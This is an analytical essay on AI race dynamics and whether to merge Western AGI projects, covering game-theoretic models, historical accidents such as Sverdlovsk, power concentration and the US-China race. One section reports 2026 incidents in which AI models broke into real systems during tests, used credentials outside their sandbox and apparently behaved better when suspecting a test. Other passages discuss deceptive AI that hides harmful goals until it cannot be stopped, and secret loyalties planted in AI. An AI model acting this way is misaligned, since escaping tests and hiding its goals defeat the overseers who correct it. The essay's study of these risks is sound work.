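A company can also learn from a competitor's release. In a model by Choi and colleagues, two firms each choose whether to release an AI system at once or test it privately first. The model has two periods, here called years. A firm that releases an unsafe system finds out within the year and withdraws it. A private test never raises a false alarm, but it may miss a fault. In the simplest version, the two systems are so alike that either both are safe or both are unsafe.

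Here are two cases with invented numbers. In both, a safe system earns $100 million a year, which the firms share if both have released it. An unsafe system costs $1 billion, which they also share.

In the first case, there is a 10% chance that the systems are unsafe, tests catch every fault, and a firm that releases a year before its rival keeps 80% of the market. In the second, the chance is 14%, tests catch 75% of faults, and the early firm keeps 60%. The table gives each firm's expected profit over the two years, in millions of dollars.

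| What the firms do in the first year | Good tests, large head start | Poor tests, small head start |
|---|---|---|
| Both release | 40 each | 16 each |
| Both test | 45 each | 12.4 each |
| One releases, the other tests | 62 for the first to release, 18 for the other | −2.4 for the first to release, 34.4 for the other |

With good tests and a large head start, each firm does better by releasing early, whatever the other does. So both release early and earn 40 each, although each would have earned 45 if both had tested. The public faces a 10% chance of an unsafe system that a test would have caught.

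If the danger in this case were 12% instead of 10%, a firm would release early only if it expected its rival to. Each firm would get 44 if both tested and only 28 if both rushed, but either outcome could happen. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of rush to the fear of missing out.

When tests are poor and the head start is small, each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does. If the rival releases, the firm that waited learns whether its own system is safe without releasing it. Both firms therefore wait and earn 12.4, although they could have earned 16 by releasing and finding out immediately.

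Waiting is a mistake for the firms in this second case, but perhaps not for anyone else. The chance that an unsafe system reaches the public is 14% if both firms release early and about 6% if both test first. Choi and colleagues find that it is best for nobody to release in the first period when a failure would do enough harm to outsiders and the two periods matter about equally. Free-riding on a rival's experiment could then make the industry safer by discouraging firms from experimenting.

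They also find that a rush is more likely when the systems are more alike. If one system is safe, the other probably is too, so each firm expects a serious competitor in the second year and gains more from a head start. Similarity also weakens one of the main arguments for having several developers. Five companies that train similar models by similar methods may have the same blind spot, and they may learn less from their experiments than they would if they took five different approaches.

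### Can people correct a failure of advanced AI?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will resemble electricity or the internet more than the atomic bomb. They think a better model changes little until companies build products from it and people reorganise their work around those products, which takes decades. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years because developers could not safely expand each round of road trials much beyond the last.

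They also cite a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of experience to keep dangerous systems away from important decisions. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it long before they gave it control of anything important. Companies may still race to cut corners, as they did in early aviation, but Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can end such races by making each company bear the consequences of its own carelessness. Their argument does not cover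 military AI.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how this filter could fail. He imagined years in which smarter systems cause fewer accidents, until people conclude that greater intelligence makes AI safer. But a clever enough system with harmful goals would also behave well while it was weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. It would act on its goals only once nobody could stop it, so a long safe record would be weak evidence that the next system is safe.

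The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Once a system can kill everyone, its developers have to get it right on the first try, because a serious mistake would leave nobody to correct it. They can practise on weaker systems, but none of those could have killed everyone. According to both arguments, the lessons of early failures will not carry over, even though those failures may be small and visible.

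Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to look for deception, and protect whatever the model might attack. Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI causes a disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that further research might show it is zero. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe the two positions as worldviews, each of which can seem obviously true to those who hold it.

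*AI is not normal technology*, a reply published on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Even if adoption is slow, whether small steps make AI safer depends largely on whether there will be systems capable enough to reveal the dangerous faults but too weak to do lasting harm with them. Developers could learn a great deal from ten years of work with such systems, but if they pass through that stage in a few months, they may not understand what they have seen until they have built something stronger.

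Where the danger arises also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor think it comes mainly from using AI, so they worry less about how fast companies develop the technology. But waiting to adopt a model protects hospitals and banks only if the model can't do much damage before its developer releases it.

### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models caused trouble outside their developers' laboratories during tests. OpenAI models got into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and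 The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that its models had behaved recklessly, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment. Supporters of small steps hope for failures like these, because they were limited, the developers found them, and the public heard about them. But they happened in testing, so slow adoption by customers could not have prevented them. A model with the same access that was trying to do damage might also have caused more harm.

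The failures changed what companies do. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now cuts off live internet access during frontier training, has its strongest models continually test the barriers around them, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds through a central system. Anthropic's next models also behaved better. Help Net Security reported in November that Claude Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

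It is less clear whether these lessons will last. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Some of the improvement might therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Blocking internet access is a more dependable fix, as long as the block works. OpenAI's filters failed in September, weeks after the company paused some training to strengthen its barriers.

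### Would a bigger warning slow the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a reason to doubt that a more serious accident, short of a catastrophe, would make AI developers slow down. In its model, the first of two developers to release AGI takes most of the prize if the system works, but both suffer the same disaster if it fails.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the system has an 80% chance of working. If it works, the leader gets 90 and the follower gets 10. If it fails, it causes a disaster and each developer loses 50. The leader also spends 10 to release the system. Leading is then worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.2 × 50 − 10 = 52 and following is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so leading is better by 54.

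Now suppose an accident convinces both developers that they would each lose 500 in a disaster. Leading is then worth −38 and following −92. Both would prefer that nobody released the system, but leading is still better than following by 54, because the leader and the follower lose the same amount in a disaster. The accident could even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, because the worse a disaster would be, the more important it seems to stop the rival from going first.

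This result assumes that somebody will release the system regardless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's decision to stop can lead the other to stop as well, so a greater danger can end the race. People may also learn from accidents that a disaster is more likely than they thought. This matters in the preemption model because a system that probably won't work is a less valuable prize. But beliefs would have to change a lot before developers preferred to follow. In the example, leading is still better by 22 if the chance of success falls to 40%. At 10%, following is better by 2, and neither developer wants to go first.

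The paper makes an exception for warnings that lead governments to change the rewards. If the leader alone faced a penalty of 300 for a failure, its expected loss would be 60, more than the 54 it gains by going first. Some warnings in aviation also worked through governments. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956 and killed 128 people, Congress created the FAA, whose rules bind every American airline, so no airline had to slow down alone.

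The break-ins of 2026 may have a similar effect. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, both of which had disclosed that their models had hacked other systems. The Commission can fine AI developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, a cost that would fall only on the company at fault. But according to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and that exemption could cover the tests in which these models escaped.

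## What dangers does a single project remove, and what dangers does it add?

Several projects give a dangerous technology more chances to go wrong than one does. Suppose that each of *n* projects has a probability *p* of making a fatal error, and that their errors are independent. All of them avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one fatal error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 10%, this comes to 10% for one project, 27% for three and 41% for five. The risk grows with the number of projects even if they aren't racing. In the comments on Forethought's note about merging the West's AGI projects, one reader compared each project to a draw from an urn of safe and unsafe AI systems. Racing may put more unsafe systems in the urn, while each extra project adds another draw.

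The 41% is too high if the projects are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose a method they all use has a 5% chance of a fatal flaw, and each project also has a separate 5.3% chance of a fatal error. Each project's total risk is still about 10%, but the chance that at least one of the five fails is about 28%. If the shared flaw were the only danger, five projects would be no riskier than one. Similarity between developers therefore weakens both this argument for merging them and the case for having several.

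Companies that use the same method can share its faults, as happened with polio vaccine production in 1955. Several American manufacturers used Jonas Salk's procedure for killing the virus with formaldehyde, although Swedish researchers had presented evidence that the procedure was unreliable. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) reports that live virus in vaccine from Cutter Laboratories led to 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths. Another company, Wyeth, was responsible for 37 cases of polio.

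Merging could also change *p*, the risk from a single project. A project with no rival has less reason to cut corners, which might lower *p*, but it also has fewer outside critics, which might raise it. But if five independent projects each carried a 10% risk, the merged project would have to be more than four times as dangerous as any one of them for merging to increase the total risk.

That comparison assumes the merged project takes only one chance. If it used everyone's computers to build five dangerous systems, it could run as much risk as five companies building one each. The reader who proposed the urn wanted a project that would inspect each system carefully, use the safe ones for safety research, and build another only when it was confident of the result. Merging doesn't guarantee any of this, but it means only one organisation has to agree to it.

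### Can one careful project protect the rest?

The formula assumes that one failure causes a catastrophe whatever the other projects do. A co-author of Forethought's note replied to the reader that one success might instead be enough to protect everyone. One careful company could show by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, which would give every other developer a reason to check for it. It might also find and share a reliable way to make AI safe, or show that a company can develop AI safely and still make money.

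To see how much depends on this disagreement, suppose that each project has an independent 40% chance (an invented figure) of learning to build AI safely.

| What a good outcome requires | Chance with one project | Chance with five projects |
|---|---|---|
| Every project succeeds | 40% | 1% |
| At least one project succeeds | 40% | 92% |

The reader doubted that one success would be enough. If a dangerous system arrives three months after a safe one, the safe one may not have had time to help much, especially if attack is easier than defence, as it may be with engineered diseases. A company that finds a way to make AI safe may also not want to share it with competitors. The reader estimated about a 75% chance that a shared solution would meaningfully change the risk, but only a 30% chance that experimental evidence of danger would.

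The author concluded that one success probably matters more for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. If so, the case for merging projects gets stronger as the technology becomes more dangerous. But a government that waits for that point may have little time left to merge them.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Developers can collectively take too many risks even if each of them wants what is best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member acts if they estimate that the action would do more good than harm. Even if their estimates are right on average, one member who is too optimistic may take a harmful action, a problem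 called the unilateralist's curse.

In one example, the true value of the action is −1, and each member's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A lone member mistakenly goes ahead 16% of the time. In a group of four, at least one member does so about half the time, and in a group of five, 58% of the time.

Merging developers into a single project removes the unilateralist's curse, but whoever runs the project can still make mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues make the same point about a rule that lets only the tallest member of the group decide. In the example, that rule would leave a 16% chance of a mistake. If five members followed a majority vote instead, a mistake would require at least three of them to be wrong, which would happen about 3% of the time. So a vote among five developers would be safer than handing the decision to one of them, as long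 as their errors are independent and the losers accept the result.

In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the following February, when scientists at a conference agreed on guidelines. But the scientists had reached a consensus, and a company that expects to make billions by going ahead may be less willing to accept its competitors' judgement.

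The curse also works in reverse when any member can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides. A pause that needs every AI company to take part has this problem, since a single refusal can make it fail.

Acting alone has sometimes done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with the same access presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues accept that dissenters may have benefited humanity overall, and argue only that the bias is real and sometimes worth correcting. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies directly to them. A single project with tight control over its staff would make it harder for anyone to release a dangerous design, but also to reveal that the project was dangerous.

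### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. Within two years its leaders had set up Biopreparat, which developed them behind a front of civilian biotechnology. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), Biopreparat had 52 sites and probably employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site. The United States had abandoned its own programme in 1969, but Soviet leaders didn't believe it, and they kept going partly because they thought they still had a rival. The Americans had likewise kept working on the atomic bomb partly because they feared a German one, although Germany had given up trying to build it.

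The Defence Ministry ran its own biological weapons sites alongside Biopreparat, including Compound 19 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people. Dhawan and colleagues report that workers there had complained about spores in the air, clogged filters and neglected maintenance. In April 1979 somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours, blowing anthrax spores over the southern edge of the city.

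Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, later used interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and weather records to work out what had happened. Most victims had lived or worked in a strip about 4 kilometres long, downwind from the compound. Sheep and cattle died up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had blown steadily in that direction on 2 April, two days before the first recorded illness. A government list used to compensate families contains 68 names.

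Senior officers at the compound knew about the leak, but nobody told the city's officials or the Defence Ministry in Moscow. Doctors had to identify the disease themselves, which they did on 11 April. More than half of the people known to have died were still alive then, so an immediate warning might have saved some of them. Officials blamed contaminated meat, put up posters about it and burned meat from vehicles entering the city. The KGB confiscated the hospital records.

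The story about the meat lasted for 13 years, until Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth as Russia's president in 1992. In 1988, after Soviet doctors presented their evidence, even Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later led the investigation that disproved the story, called it plausible (Wampler and Blanton 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the region in 1979, believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him too.

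After the accident, the Soviet Union moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, where it developed a strain three times as lethal. Western governments learned much of what they knew about Biopreparat from two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Kanatjan Alibekov in 1992.

Alibekov told PBS Frontline that the leak might have killed hundreds of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the rest of Sverdlovsk, which seems too high. Between 1% and 2% of the workers at a ceramics factory close to the compound caught anthrax. If all 1.2 million people in the city had been exposed as heavily, at most about 24,000 would have caught it, and the cloud was much too narrow to cover the city. But the plant could have released a lot more spores than it did, whether less than a gram escaped, as Meselson and colleagues estimated, or far more,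 as American weapons experts thought.

The Soviet programme was a state monopoly with some internal competition. Davis writes that Biopreparat often gave the same project to several facilities to see which had the best idea. This may have produced better weapons, but no facility could publicly expose another's mistakes. The programme was secret both because it broke a treaty and because it had no outside competitors, so a lawful project that accepted inspectors might behave very differently.

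Private companies hide their failures too. The report on Wyeth's polio cases remained confidential, even from public health authorities. But the faulty Cutter vaccine was off the market by 27 April 1955, about two weeks after children began receiving it. Doctors could report what they saw, and having several manufacturers made it easier to see which vaccine was at fault, because people who had received other manufacturers' vaccine didn't show the same pattern of cases.

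### How merging concentrates power

An AGI project might be safe in the engineering sense but still dangerous because of what its owners could do with it. Power concentration means that few people control a decisive technology and few others can check them. Forethought describes three ways a merger would increase it.

The merged project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems. Companies that compete for customers have to offer better products sooner and at lower prices, which spreads the technology's power among the people who buy them. The project would probably also work more closely with the US government, since the president could follow one project much more closely than five. The government and the project would then be less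 independent, and each would have more access to the other's power.

Some of this power is worrying even if nobody abuses it. Everyone else would depend on the project's goodwill, and its leaders would have less need to persuade anyone. Most people behave reasonably partly because they need the cooperation of others about as powerful as they are. Leaders who no longer needed anyone's cooperation would lose that restraint.

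The project's founders could try to limit its power from the start. Forethought suggests making its capabilities and risk assessments widely visible, and restricting its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. But it is hard to see what would stop a powerful enough project from ignoring these limits, and Forethought had seen no plan that came close to solving this.

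This is the main reason Forethought leans against merging. It also expects the benefits of merging to be modest, because regulation could control much of the racing between Western companies, and competition can sometimes improve safety. A critic can reasonably doubt both claims, and Forethought lists the failure of such regulation among the ways it might be wrong. But the same government would have to regulate the companies or run the single project, so if it is too weak or careless to regulate well, that is also a reason to worry about how it would run a project.

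Whether merging projects reduces the total danger depends heavily on how likely AI is to escape human control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that merging would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a quarter but add five percentage points to the chance of a permanent human dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of a takeover is 8%, merging removes two percentage points of risk and adds five, but if it is 40%, merging removes ten and adds five. The Forethought paper puts the chance of a takeover below 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates, and says it does not model the trade-off. Someone who agreed with the paper about the political risks but thought a takeover was much more likely could therefore favour merging.

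### Using AI to seize power

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to obey. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI systems and robots could replace these people, so one person might be able to seize a country with almost no human support.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three dangers. The first is AI that openly obeys one leader, such as a robot army that puts the president's orders above the law. The second is secret loyalty, where AI seems to serve the public but covertly works for somebody else. The head of a project could have AI researchers build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, which could then pass it on to later systems, including those that armies and governments eventually use. The third is exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, designing weapons or planning political strategy.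 A few people could use such AI to plan a coup and to make secret loyalties harder for anyone else to detect.

A single project would make the last two dangers worse. If it were far ahead of everybody else, nobody outside would know enough to check its systems for secret loyalties. The project could check them itself, but it might have to use AI with the same secret loyalties. Several projects of similar ability could have their systems monitor one another. The army could also buy from more than one project, so that a fault or a secret loyalty in one project's systems wouldn't affect every weapon.

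Competition might also help a plotter, because, as Forethought notes, the head of a company in a fierce race could more easily justify moving fast without proper checks. But the plotter would also need to get past the other companies.

Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government sets one up, they want courts, legislators and ideally allied countries to oversee it, several organisations to sell access to its systems, and no one official to have too much power over its decisions. They acknowledge that a leader trying to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. But some would be hard for one person to remove, and good safeguards might prevent a leader from getting the opportunity to seize power.

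All of this is a forecast, made in 2025, about AI much more capable than the systems of that year. Nobody has carried out such a coup, so there is no record to use in estimating how likely one is. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world but calls the uncertainty about its scale high.

### Would the technology be harder to steal?

A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to develop it. Merging the companies' projects into one would leave fewer security systems to break into. The merged project would also have more money for security than any one company, and would probably get the government's best protection.

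But a single project would be a more valuable target. Forethought expects it to attract more serious attacks, and earlier, when its defences might not be ready. If it grew large enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies had together. Soviet spies obtained the plutonium bomb's design from Los Alamos despite the exceptional secrecy Groves imposed.

If five projects each had an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen, there would be a 41% chance of at least one theft. A single project would therefore be safer even if its own chance of theft were three times as high, at 30%. But the government could provide strong security for several companies or require them to pay for it, and they might accept the cost because they have so much to gain from staying in business.

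Forethought thinks a merger would make the weights harder to steal but give thieves a stronger motive, and doesn't know which effect would be larger. That may depend on the thief. Better security could stop a criminal group however much it wanted the weights, while a country such as China could try much harder to steal them because they were more valuable. Merging might therefore do more to keep dangerous AI from small groups than from rival states.

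### Building critics into the project

A single project could try to replace some of the scrutiny that competitors would provide. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the US government should create such a project, but describes how to make it safer. Technical staff would report on their models at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind them grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. A team separate from the people managing the risks would estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project from training a new model.

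Staff could also raise objections anonymously through a protected channel, with someone else representing them. The people running the channel would have to resolve each objection as well as record it. This might have helped at Sverdlovsk, where workers had already complained about the filters. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a version of CRITIC, a system that American agencies use to send critical intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delivery time of these messages to the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

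Either the project's leaders or its technical staff could order an emergency pause. If many people each had this power, the most pessimistic of them would decide whether the project paused, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. That seems acceptable for a short pause, since the project can resume if the alarm was false, but it would be a poor way to make permanent decisions.

These proposals address ignorance better than bad intentions. Faster warnings and an independent estimate of the risk would help a leader who wants to avoid a disaster, but one who wants to seize power could appoint loyal people to the board. The people who noticed might have no competitor, journalist or court they could safely tell.

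### Power in the hands of a few companies

Power can become concentrated even when several companies develop AI. When Davidson and colleagues wrote their report in April 2025, only three companies had ever led a difficult test of scientific knowledge that they used to compare AI models. They expected the number of leading projects to fall as costs rose. The first company to have AI do most of its AI research might also pull far ahead. They think there is a serious risk that an executive or a senior official could use AI to seize power, even if several companies have similar abilities.

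More companies also mean more people who might try to seize power. If each company had a 5% chance of being run by someone willing to do so, there would be a 14% chance of at least one such person among three companies. But each company's leader would face two rivals with similar technology, while a single project's leader would face none. Whether three companies are safer than one depends on whether the other two would be willing and able to stop the third in time.

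Companies may also restrict access for good reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. *The coup that arrived early* argues that this programme, Project Glasswing, gave a small coalition control over a capability that could help with a coup, even though Anthropic's intentions seemed genuine. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A company with customers has a commercial reason to widen access, but a state project might not.

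Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first project to build AGI might become powerful enough to govern the world, a government-led project would be better than a private one. Company boards were not designed to control political power, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Even if the board kept control, it would answer to shareholders, who are a small part of society. The argument covers only this scenario and doesn't show that a government project would be better overall.

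A private company is also less likely than a government project to end up in that position, because its government has an army, can monitor the company and can take it over. Nobody inside the country has the same power over a government's own project. Forethought therefore prefers a project shared by several democratic countries, so that if one government became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

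## Would one national project calm the race between countries or start one?

Merging the American AI companies would end the race between them, but the merged project would still have Chinese competitors. Supporters see this competition as a reason for a national project, because they think the United States has to reach the most powerful AI before China does and could do so more safely if it were well ahead. Critics reply that a project founded for this purpose may itself start a race between the two countries.

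In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a national project its top recommendation. Its *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The details were less like the Manhattan Project. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and give AI equipment a "DX rating", which requires suppliers to fill the government's orders before anyone else's. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (*U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI*, 2025) that the commission had left the arrangements to the executive branch. Several companies could therefore take the money and keep competing with one another.

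Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had described something closer to a single project that June. In "The Project", part of his *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading companies would more or less voluntarily merge into a national effort, with a few hundred core researchers working at a secure site. He thought the companies might work for the Defense Department, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, without literally being nationalised, and he wanted allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to join. He offered this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option. He argued that private companies couldn't keep their models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would amount to a weapon.

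### What a longer lead would buy

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a companion essay in Situational Awareness, makes the safety argument for a large lead. Aschenbrenner expects a dangerous period in which AI does most AI research and improves faster than people can study it. A country only two months ahead would rush through this period for fear of losing its place. A country two years ahead could use some of its lead, for example, to stop for six months and check that it could control its systems. Armstrong and colleagues' model partly supports this, since the winner can take more precautions when the second-best team is further behind.

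Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once China can see that it is going to lose the race. China would accept safety rules and limits on dangerous uses in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. He doubts that a treaty could work earlier, because if a few months' lead is decisive, either country could break the treaty in secret and win before the other caught up.

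A merger could extend a country's lead by allowing it to train larger models sooner. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated what a project could do if it spent as large a share of American national income as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year. By the end of 2027, it could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed and about two years ahead of the existing trend. Its chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average.

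Much of this money would have been spent even without a project. Berg and Ho expected AI hardware in the United States to cost an average of about $230 billion a year if existing trends continued. A merger would let one developer use all of that hardware. By their estimate, pooling alone would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. The computing power used for the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would move development forward by about a year, and only once.

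They estimated how fast a project could go with enough money and political support, but did not predict that there would be one. They also warned that such a large jump might take longer than the chip supply alone would require, because developers have to run smaller experiments first. A cautious project might want to keep this practical limit on its speed.

The United States already has far more computing power than China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028. This comparison covers only two sites, but the gap in chip production is also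 wide. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. China's advantage is electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast expansion of China's power supply that could help it narrow the gap.

If computing power grows fourfold a year, a 25-fold gap would take a little over two years to make up. Yet the best Chinese models are only some months behind, partly because Chinese companies also use foreign chips. They can also learn from published research, American products and perhaps stolen secrets. A merger that added a year's worth of computing power might therefore add much less than a year to the actual lead.

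This makes security central to the case for a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese state has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. If that is true, better security might lengthen the American lead more than pooling the companies' resources would. But the paper warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure. The government could also improve security at several companies without merging them.

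### Would China stand still?

In Forethought's note on merging the West's AGI projects, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson accept that going faster at first could let the United States go more slowly later. But they warn that China might respond by merging its own companies, and might do so more efficiently. The American project might also lose time to bureaucracy, or produce fewer new ideas without competition.

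Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States would reach superintelligence in year 5 and China in year 6, and that a country can get there one year sooner by merging its projects into one.

| What happens | United States ready | China ready | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country merges its companies | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year |
| Only the United States merges | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years |
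| Both merge | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year |
| Both merge, but bureaucracy costs the American project a year | Year 5 | Year 5 | None |

Aschenbrenner's argument requires the outcome in the second row. In the third row, the United States keeps the same lead, and everybody has a year less to prepare. Pooling multiplies whatever computing power a country already has, so China could gain about as much time from pooling as the United States, even with far fewer chips. Forethought acknowledges that China may have too few chips to compete whatever it does, in which case a merger could lengthen the American lead and reduce the pressure to race.

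A lead also improves safety only if the country uses some of it to be more cautious. Forethought points out that if leaders justify a project by the need to beat China, they may find it politically harder to stop at the crucial moment, even if they have more time. In September 2026 President Trump gave America's lead as a reason not to slow down, although the safety case for a lead depends on using it to do so. The record of the atomic bomb is mixed. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed after its German rival dropped out, but the American programme slowed down after the war, when no other country had a bomb.

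Critics also doubt that China is racing to build AGI. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* argues that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission based its call for a race on "threadbare evidence". The commission documents heavy Chinese investment in AI, including for military use, and notes that China built an atomic bomb through a national programme by 1964. This shows that China wants to lead in AI and can run a dedicated project, but not that it has started one for AGI. Oddly, the commission also lists the inefficiency of state-directed innovation among China's weaknesses.

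Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also note that Washington has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government set on winning a race would be unlikely to do. But they warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep talking as though it already were. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that Aschenbrenner's essays help to bring about the dangerous world they describe.

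China could have a serious project despite the lack of public evidence, since such a project would probably be secret. In 1942, American officials also had no evidence that Germany was close to building a bomb, but it was still reasonable to worry that it was.

### The Manhattan Trap

Even if both countries are ready to race, winning may not be worth much. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if what supporters of a race believe is true, racing is extremely dangerous. These supporters believe that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, large enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival.

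The first danger is war. If China believed that an American project was about to make its nuclear weapons useless, it might prefer a limited attack on American data centres or chip factories to permanent defeat. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of this:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
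- The project might stay secret. But its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would be hard to hide.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be close, and the United States would have no lead to spend on safety.

Spying leads to a similar problem. The lead disappears if China can steal the project's results, but China has more reason to attack if it can't.

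The second danger is that the winner loses control of its system. For a country to gain a decisive advantage before others can respond, AI has to improve very suddenly. Sudden improvement leaves the least time to check whether old methods of control still work, and losing control of a system that can defeat the armies of great powers would be catastrophic. The third danger is that whoever commanded such a system could overpower the country's own institutions as well as its enemies, and so end the democracy that the race was meant to defend.

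Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. The two-developer example of a race, in which going fast was better whatever the other did, was a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each country would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. The table gives their numbers for a trust dilemma, with the American payoff first, and changes one of them to produce a prisoner's dilemma. (Their published table fits their explanation only if the second player's payoff comes first.)

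| What the two countries do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Only the United States races | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| Only China races | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

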